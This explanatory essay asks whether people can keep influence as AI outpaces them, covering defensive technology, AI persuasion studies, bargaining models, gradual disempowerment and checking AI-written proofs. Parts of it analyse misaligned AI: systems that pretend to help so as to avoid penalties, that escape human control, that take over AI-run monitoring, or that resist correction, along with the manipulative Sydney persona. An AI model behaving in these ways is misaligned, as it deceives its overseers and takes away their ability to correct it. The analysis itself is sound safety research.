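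Even a small speedup can matter when AI improves quickly. If the relevant capability doubles every 3.6 months, a system six months behind the latest one is about a third as capable. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that speeding up a useful tool also requires less agreement than slowing down a dangerous one. One group can build a negotiation tool by itself, but a company that abandons a dangerous product may leave the market to a competitor.

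The proposal has risks. Better coordination tools could help a small clique seize power, or let one side make extortionate threats that it can't back out of. Work on automated alignment research might speed up AI research generally. A new generation of models might also make a carefully built tool worthless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would therefore aim for short-term gains at critical moments and invest in things that last, such as good datasets.

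Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more concerned with who controls the tools. In *d/acc* (2025), he sets out his philosophy of defensive acceleration, which is to favour technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He would counter disease by speeding up air filtering, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. He wants to prevent hacking with mathematical proofs that critical software is correct, and sandboxes that isolate programs from each other. He would counter manipulation with prediction markets, public fact-checking such as Community Notes on the social network X, and personal AI systems that run on their owner's device.

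Buterin applies this to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. At the upper figure, these measures would only just stop measles, and an engineered virus might spread more easily.

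His argument also depends on the second-strongest AI being on people's side. If the best systems cooperate with one another, or share a flaw because developers trained them in similar ways, a defensive AI might fail when people need it.

Buterin takes seriously the objection that there may be too little time to build all this. He would make people liable for harm done with AI. Liability might extend to owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

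### Deliberation and forecasting

The best-known test of AI as an aid to group decisions is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Members of a group write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticise the most promising statement, and the system writes a new version.

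The study involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, modestly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the first drafts reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts gave minorities extra weight.

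Tessler and colleagues thought the main benefit of an AI mediator was that it could serve far more groups than human mediators can. But people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people. That would save time, but people would lose some understanding, since they often learn what they think by having to answer someone who disagrees.

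Whether agreement is the right target is also disputed. The critic Volpe argues that a machine built to find consensus may conflict with deliberation, which depends on people being free to reason together wherever that leads. A statement that everyone can accept may leave out the disagreement that most needed settling. The participants were also not deciding anything, so a government could ignore such discussions, however many it held.

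AI forecasting is easier to score, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters had an error score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

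Forecasts of that quality could help the regulator choose which drugs to investigate first. They would help less with questions such as whether people will still control AI in 2050, because nobody can check the answer in time. The regulator would have to assume that a good record on short-term questions carries over to that one. Even with a perfect forecast of a decision's likely results, people would still have to decide whether they wanted those results.

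### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is stronger and less reassuring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a chat about something non-political.

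| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Some later returned for another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

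Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its persuasive advantage more than coaching the humans did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with persuasiveness.

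Institutions can defend themselves against persuasive AI without needing smarter people. A regulator could limit the length of submissions and require a day between replies, much as courts cap the length of written arguments. An AI under those rules might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, but companies can already hire champion debaters.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up. The researchers could tell by using an automated system that picked out each claim and checked it against the web. Buterin wants people to have a similar system running while they talk, so that a persuasive AI faces a person plus a slightly weaker AI on that person's side. None of the four experiments gave participants such a helper. A helper that only removed falsehoods would still leave many true but one-sided claims,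 so it would also need to supply the other side of the argument.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. So the AI could change behaviour as well as stated opinions, though it is easy to agree to give away a few pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single chat months before an election would therefore probably have little effect on the result. A chat just before a vote, or an AI adviser that a minister talks to every day, could matter much more, but the study tested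 neither.

### When one model does everything

These experiments used general-purpose models instructed to persuade, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The same models can write code, summarise a treaty or check facts. An AI that can predict which statement a group will endorse can also help someone manipulate that group. If each new general-purpose model brings all these abilities at once, nobody can arrange for AI that checks facts to arrive eight months before AI that writes persuasive text.

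The abilities don't arrive entirely together, because developers still choose what to train. Developers can measure persuasion quickly and cheaply through clicks, sales and donations, while it may take years to find out whether advice to a regulator was good. Without deliberate investment in the other abilities, persuasion will therefore tend to improve first. Developers can partly correct this with better tests of advice and negotiation, and by withholding data that would help train more persuasive models. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with how well they worked could be used for such training.

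Even when the abilities arrive together, people start using them at different times. Suppose a new model can both write and check drug applications, and companies adopt it after one month while the agency takes eighteen. The companies then have a 17-month head start. Releasing the model three months earlier to everyone doesn't change this. Giving the agency three months' early access cuts the head start to 14 months, if adoption takes as long as before. Halving the agency's adoption time cuts it to eight months.

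For general models, investment, access and adoption probably offer the best chance of changing which capabilities arrive first. Investors can favour defensive companies. For example, 80,000 Hours describes a programme inspired by defensive acceleration that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched. AI companies can give regulators and auditors early access. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that people join the institutions responsible for democratic oversight and help them automate their work.

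Governments will probably be the slowest to adopt AI. Buterin noted in 2025 that large parts of government still ran on pen and paper. He thinks getting defensive AI to everyone within a few years would be very hard, and he would start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers, many of whom already consult several AI systems. Starting with this group is more achievable, but it would leave voters exposed to AI-driven persuasion.

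Whoever grants access to AI also gains influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest have the best AI, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for. A company that offers regulators its newest model first may help them keep up, but the company also chooses which regulators get the model and when.

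## What humans can bargain with when AI needs them less

Like the companies that control access to AI, ordinary people have influence partly because they supply something that others need. They work, pay taxes and buy products. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence even if no AI system rebels.

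Co-development might prevent this if becoming more capable kept people necessary for longer. Whether it would depends on how much AI must still need people for them to be able to bargain for a good outcome, and on which people it needs.

### Gradual disempowerment

People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence it just by being needed, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

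Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A café has to please its customers because they have money, and they mostly have money because employers need their labour. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach ordinary customers. Businesses would then have more reason to serve the owners of AI, or AI systems that make purchases themselves.

Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, and automated police and armies would remove the people who can refuse an order. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions built while a government needs its citizens can apparently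 outlast some of that need, though Norway's government still needs its citizens for nearly everything except part of its revenue.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

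People might lose influence only in relative terms, growing richer while making a shrinking share of society's decisions. In the worse case, the loss would be absolute, and AI would outbid people for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

An obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect living standards, but people would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

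Expecting AI to replace people can also make it happen sooner. If a student expects AI to review drug applications by the time she qualifies, she has little reason to spend eight years training for the job, and the agency has little reason to pay for her training. The agency will then have fewer good reviewers and a stronger case for using AI. This is a problem for co-development, which needs people to keep investing in skills they may not use for long.

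*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. This is a weakness, because workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and a collapse in consumer spending would cut the revenue that pays for data centres. Either could interrupt the process. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition pushes each company and country to continue, so people would have to notice the problem and agree on a response while they still had the power to carry it out.

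It is also unclear to what extent people have been treated well because they were needed. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who supply little labour. But pensioners vote and have working children, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody's labour mattered.

### A model of the bargain

Mohseni's bargaining model gives a more exact answer to how much AI must need people. In the model, the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources, which covers land, energy, chips and everything else. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The model treats the AI as if it pursued a goal of its own, without assuming anything about what goes on inside it. The bargain depends on four other quantities:

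- θ is AI independence, the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human contributions. It runs from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where it doesn't need people at all.
- κ is the AI's capability, or how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources.
- s is human productivity, or how much people get out of resources. It was 1 before AI.
- x̄ is the share that sustains human labour and the institutions and infrastructure behind it. If people get less, they stop contributing.

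People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, they had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They match this baseline after AI when sx = 1, which requires a share of

x_h = 1/s

If AI-era technology makes resources four times as productive for people, they need a quarter of the resources to live as well as before.

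Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it keeps everything, people stop contributing and it produces κθ. If it gives them a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if x is more than x_h. A deal can therefore benefit both sides only if

θ < 1 − the larger of x_h and x̄

In this model, the AI's capability κ cancels out, so a large capability gap doesn't by itself end trade. An AI a million times as capable as people will still trade for their help if it depends on them enough, because its extra capability increases what it gains from their help as much as what it could make alone. The gap ends trade only if AI also becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable, which Mohseni assumes but does not derive.

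The table shows the limit on θ when it takes 5 per cent of resources to sustain human labour.

| Human productivity, s | Share people need, x_h | Exchange can work while θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.95 |

Higher human productivity helps a lot until s reaches 20. Beyond that, the limit on θ stays at 0.95 because the AI must still pay the 5 per cent that keeps people working. If θ reaches 1, exchange fails however productive people are. If θ starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 a year, exchange can last five years when s is 4 and nine years when s is 20.

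The model has no variable for what people know or can do, and the AI itself raises s, so treating a rise in s as co-development is an interpretation. A cheap cure or a better solar panel makes resources more productive for people even if nobody understands how it works, so AI-first development could raise s just as much as co-development. Human skill would support exchange more directly by keeping θ low, which requires people to stay good at something that AI needs and can't do well enough itself.

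People also won't necessarily get a deal just because it is possible. If talks fail, they may lose land or other resources to the AI, so they may accept terms that leave them worse off than before it existed. An AI with all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have after a breakdown, whichever is more. Suppose s is 4 and a breakdown would halve people's pre-AI payoff. The AI could then leave them with only that half, even if it could produce nothing without them. If s were 40, the 5 per cent needed to keep people working would give them a payoff of 0.86, compared with 0.63 before the AI. High productivity therefore protects people from hard bargaining as long as the AI still needs their labour.

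On Mohseni's illustrative path, with s at 3, people fall below their baseline when θ reaches about 0.34, although a better deal remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. The AI's bargaining power causes this gap. The path is invented, so it doesn't predict dates, but it shows that people can lose out well before AI can do without them.

People's other source of leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining failed, for instance by shutting down data centres. Against a fully independent AI, they would have to be able to destroy more than 25 per cent of its potential output if s = 4, or more than 5 per cent if s = 20. But a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of AI output as that output grows. Damage equal to 30 per cent of output today would equal 3 per cent once output had grown tenfold. People may therefore want to halt the transition early, since a party whose power is growing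 can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

### Comparative advantage and wages

Many economists would object that people can remain useful even if AI is better at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) makes this case using comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up by doing a task. Suppose a given amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for the appointment produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human gets the job.

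Comparative advantage can keep human labor valuable if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power may be such a limit, because people don't need chips to work, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. If AI's owners could always turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but the land and care they needed had become more valuable for other purposes.

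Smith thinks that governments would probably prevent mass starvation and that energy may not be the main limit on computing. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years for reasons other than energy. Still, when reposting the essay in 2026, Smith supported laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

Mohseni summarises economic models of full automation by Pascual Restrepo and by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In these models, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. In the medical example, an AI appointment is worth five human ones. If the computing for it costs $2,000, replacing one human appointment costs $400, so the doctor can charge her full $200. If the computing costs $50, replacing a human appointment costs $10, so she can charge at most $10.

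Smith replies that computing won't become cheap in this sense, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. The disagreement is about whether the computing that replaces a worker will cost more than the worker needs to live on. The answer depends more on chips, land, energy and law than on how skilled people become.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people the share they need in the bargaining model. It implies that they still add something, so θ is below 1, but they must add more than the share they need. If θ is 0.9, people add 10 per cent to the AI's output, so they could bargain for 5 per cent of resources but not 25 per cent. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise people's share, but only up to 10 per cent.

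High wages during the joint period don't guarantee high wages later. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations. In the model, wages rise while AI automates some tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but they collapse before AI has automated the last task.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson emphasises AI that complements people for this reason. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, he writes that people who remain indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". Co-development would help to the extent that it produced AI that complements people. That help could be permanent if new tasks for people kept appearing, as they have in the past. But a company choosing between AI that helps its staff and AI that replaces them will decide based on its own costs, without considering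 the effect on its staff's political influence.

### How aligned AI would have to be

Once exchange fails, people stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. The model represents alignment as α, the weight that the AI puts on people's payoff, with 1 − α left for its own goal. Suppose the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. Giving people slightly more resources costs it (1 − α)κ per unit. At the baseline share, the same resources raise people's payoff by s/e per unit, which the AI values at αs/e. It gives people more than the baseline share only if

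α > κ/(κ + s/e)

With κ at 100 and s at 4, the required alignment is about 0.99. It falls to 0.93 if s rises to 20, and to 0.73 if s reaches 100. The required alignment stays at 0.73 as long as human productivity rises as fast as AI capability. If κ then rises to 1,000 while s remains at 100, the required alignment rises to 0.96.

These values depend on the chosen units. Counting the AI's output in units ten times as large would change κ from 100 to 10 and the first answer from 0.99 to 0.87. The direction of the effects is more informative than the numbers. More capable AI needs to care more, and caring for people takes fewer resources when they get more out of each one.

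The claim that the AI must become almost perfectly aligned depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. It assumes that as the AI improves, it keeps finding more valuable uses for resources, faster than people's needs shrink. In simulated cases where the AI was very independent and had strong bargaining power, and people had much to lose from a breakdown, the median required alignment was 0.98 with such goals and 0.51 when the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, but an open-ended goal can use any amount.

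Matthew Barnett argues more optimistically, and Mohseni partly accepts, that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited and people want only goods and services, it can satisfy them with few resources or leave them alone. This seems right, but it fails if the AI has a use for the land and energy that people use, and it doesn't cover people who also want to be able to correct the AI.

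Human correction can stop the AI from reaching its goal, while providing people with food and housing does not. The more likely oversight is to lead to correction, the more aligned the AI must be to accept it. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI's goal is limited and fully met unless people correct it. If full human control means a 10 per cent chance of correction, the AI will accept it if its alignment is at least about 0.17. If the chance is 90 per cent, the required alignment is 0.64.

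### Competition among AI systems

Even well-aligned AI could lose out to AI that keeps more for itself. Suppose AI systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned ones leave 25 per cent to people while misaligned ones leave nothing. Misaligned systems will then spread unless penalties take at least 25 per cent of their resources on average. If a system that gets caught loses half its resources, monitors must catch at least half of the misaligned systems. If people need only 5 per cent, catching a tenth is enough.

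The monitoring becomes fragile if AI systems do it themselves. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of misaligned systems when nearly all the monitors are aligned, and a smaller share as misaligned systems spread among the monitors. If 25 per cent goes to people, misaligned systems take over once they exceed 44 per cent of the population. If 5 per cent goes to people, the threshold is 89 per cent. One very generous AI can't solve the problem either, because the less generous systems would let it pay for everyone, and it would shrink relative to them with every payment.

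This result assumes that competition rewards AI systems for keeping resources. Developers may instead copy the systems that serve customers best. Mohseni counts this as a penalty on systems that serve them less well.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how selective human support could make helpful AI spread. They consider a family of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure, as copies of one model do. Each copy either uses all its resources to replicate or uses some of them to help people. Occasionally a shared software flaw, power shortage or shutdown disables the whole family. People then restore the copies that helped them and leave the others switched off.

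Suppose such a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each cycle of training and deployment, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent. If no copies help, the family grows fastest but dies out at the first failure. If all of them help, it survives intact but grows 10 per cent less in every normal cycle. If a fifth of them help, it grows only 2 per cent less and keeps a fifth of its copies after a failure. After fifty cycles with one failure, this mixed family is about thirteen times as large as the fully helpful one.

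Helping works like insurance, and no copy has to plan for it or care about people. In the long run, competition favours families in which the share of helpful copies is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a)/(2a − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2a − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the chance of a failure, c is the cost of helping, and h is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. Targeting accuracy, a, is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and also the chance that they refuse an unhelpful one. The table keeps p at 2 per cent and c at 10 per cent.

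| Targeting accuracy, a | AI can't restore itself (h = 0) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helpful behaviour disappears while the AI still depends heavily on people. If people identify helpful copies perfectly, helping no longer benefits the AI once it can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. If they identify helpful copies 85 per cent of the time, even a completely dependent AI gains nothing from helping.

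AI might become less dependent on people by investing in its own backups. Competition would favor building backups over helping people once backups gave more protection for the same resources. Growth in the number of AI systems could have the same effect on its own if only a limited number of engineers could restore them, though a single software patch can sometimes repair every copy at once.

People might also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AI, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they checked. In the model, people who check then have fewer children and gradually disappear. Biological evolution is far too slow for this to matter soon, but companies and governments could leave the checking to each other within a few years. In practice, companies also decide which AI models to restore, and they will tend to restore the profitable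 ones, so the mechanism protects the public only to the extent that profit depends on serving it.

Rewards in normal times work much better than restoration alone. If people target rewards with 90 per cent accuracy, rewards worth an eighth of an AI system's normal output are enough to make fully helpful families grow fastest, even if AI can restore itself. But people would have to keep rewards at that share of output as the AI economy grew, which becomes difficult if they produce a shrinking share of what AI uses.

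AI systems may also help people, but too little to keep the human population from declining. In simulations over a wide range of invented values, Lo and Zhao found enough help to prevent a decline in only 2.4 per cent of cases when people offered restoration alone, and in 36 per cent when they also offered rewards worth a fifth of normal output. These figures are not probabilities, since nobody knows realistic values for the chance of a failure or the cost of helping. In the model, an AI population that can't restore itself at all never drives people to extinction, because it collapses when too few people are left to repair it.

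Harsh penalties can't simply replace selective support. Suppose helping reduces an AI system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. If evaluators misjudge one system in ten, helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty for seeming unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 per cent of growth. Openly selfish systems grow fastest if the penalty is smaller, and pretenders do if it is larger, because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never penalise good pretenders. So Mohseni's advice to keep penalties high enough needs an upper limit too, unless evaluators become very accurate.

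### Which people have leverage

Even if AI depended heavily on human labour, most people could have no leverage. If an AI can buy the same contribution from any of several groups, the groups will undercut each other until none gets more than it would have without a deal. Mohseni shows that this holds however much the AI needs the contribution. People have leverage when they control a chokepoint, meaning something that AI can't get elsewhere.

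Skilled people have little leverage if others can easily take their place. If twenty countries accept a drug approval from any one of their regulators, companies can go to the most lenient one, and a strict regulator loses its leverage however skilled its reviewers are. Similarly, training a million people to do a job that AI still needs humans to do makes each of them more capable but also easier to replace. They gain leverage only if they can act together, as in a union.

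In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the computing supply chain and stays above its pre-AI baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. The other 95 per cent need an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The gap comes from the assumption that the majority bargains less effectively and loses more if talks fail. If the majority had the elite's advantages, it would also need no alignment when θ is 0.5.

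Governments often consider controlling chips and data centres as a way to keep AI safe. The example suggests that this control would preserve human leverage over AI, but mostly for the people who hold it. Everyone else would have to rely on those people's goodwill, or on having enough power over them. Democratic control of chips and data centres might therefore increase most people's influence more than improving their own skills would.

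### Property and law

People might not need leverage if the law protected what they own. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the priority is for people and AI to accept the same law, and that people could then live on income from their property, much as retired people do. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that people and AI gain more from trading repeatedly than from fighting.

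Mohseni replies that rights to trade keep the peace only while trade is worth more to AI than breaking the rules, and that trade loses this value as AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AI systems, which may need nothing from people, from their argument. A law that still protected people would need someone to enforce it. If AI enforced it, people would depend on that AI's alignment.

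The best reason to expect such a law to last is that AI systems might need it to deal with each other. If they held property under the same rules as people, seizing human property could make their own less secure. But legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's, and AI systems could probably distinguish themselves from people quite clearly. Shared law seems most useful while AI still partly depends on people, when it can make cooperation a habit and people still work in the courts. It protects people much less if theirs are the only claims that AI could ignore without consequences.

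### Copying an AI's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a different reason for optimism, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people with aligned AI could use any strategy for gaining influence that a misaligned AI with similar resources could use. If people began with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should keep about 99 per cent of the influence. They wouldn't have to be as capable as the misaligned AI, because their own AI would be. If this is right, human influence depends much more on alignment and the distribution of resources than on whether people became more capable before AI did.

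The assumption is compatible with Mohseni's conclusion, since it relies on alignment and not on AI needing people. It is less clear whether people could copy every strategy. They need food, clean air and time to decide what they want, and a misaligned AI may need none of these. The AI could threaten to release a disease that harms only people, who would have no equivalent threat.

Living costs alone could slowly erode people's lead over a misaligned AI. Suppose resources double every year when their owner reinvests all the returns. An AI that starts with 1 per cent of resources and reinvests everything would catch up in about 34 years if people spent a quarter of their returns on themselves, and in about 180 years if they spent 5 per cent. People who can live well on little would therefore keep their lead far longer, but either way they would have decades to use their initial advantage to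 contain the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition between AI owners could push people out of work, government and culture even if each AI system faithfully did what its owner asked. Aligned AI could help the owners agree to stop, but they would have to want an agreement and be able to enforce it. People with few resources and no AI working for them would have little means of negotiating this way.

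The argument also depends on people giving aligned AI a very large role, because a strategy that required human approval at every step would be too slow to compete. People would have to be confident that the AI was aligned before giving it that role, and it might already be better than they were at the work they would judge it by.

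## Whether people can still judge a more capable AI

People can only decide sensibly how large a role to give AI if they can tell good AI work from bad. They could lose that ability because AI improves beyond what they can follow, or because their own skills decline when AI does the work they used to practise on. If a drug regulator's reviewers are as skilled as ever but face harder applications, it needs better ways to check the applications. If its reviewers have become less skilled, it needs to give them practice.

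### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever found the answer or know how they found it.

Mathematicians can get a similar advantage by translating a proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the translated proof passes, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, even if no living mathematician could have written the proof. An ordinary written proof has to be checked by a person, who may need to be nearly as good at mathematics as its author to spot a subtle mistake.

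OpenAI tested both situations on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version.

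OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how selective the release was.

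People can't check hundreds of such papers quickly. If each manuscript took an expert one working week, checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one was formally verified.

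More formalisation would help with this, and AI can do much of it. In September, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17. If those figures are typical, a Lean version adds only about a fifth to the time, and the share of unchecked results could shrink quickly.

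### What a proof checker can't settle

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), written about an earlier OpenAI release, explains that a proof that passes in Lean is guaranteed only to prove the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement is the one the mathematicians care about. A small slip in a definition could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would still accept the proof.

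Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably correct, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

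Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. Scientific American reports that OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August, and that experts who knew the literature found two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Understanding takes longer still. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said people would need time to understand the October results and fit them into existing knowledge, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Infobae reports that one mathematician couldn't follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A person can safely use a computer-verified theorem without understanding its proof. But without that understanding, it is much harder to decide which problem to work on next, or to notice that a line of research is going nowhere.

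Machine-checked proofs make AI-first development less dangerous in one respect, because people can trust a checked proof even when it comes from a system far more capable than they are. But people still keep less influence over where the field goes.

### Judging work that a computer can't check

Most important decisions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose an AI recommends approving a drug and forecasts that this will prevent 10,000 deaths over twenty years. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and rerun the statistical analysis. But they would have to wait twenty years to see how many patients died, and they would never see how many would have died without the approval. When they had to decide, they might not be able to tell whether the forecast was accurate or only persuasive.

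Some AI developers expect this problem to grow. An OpenAI researcher who worked on a model for competition mathematics told Scientific American that the tasks involved in artificial general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not" because they will be harder and more loosely specified.

Reviewers can reduce their work by checking a random sample of claims. If they check 60 of an application's 2,000 claims and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the claims are wrong. This works well for catching ordinary carelessness. But if the application depends on one false claim, the sample has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. Reviewers also still need enough skill to recognise a mistake in the claims they check.

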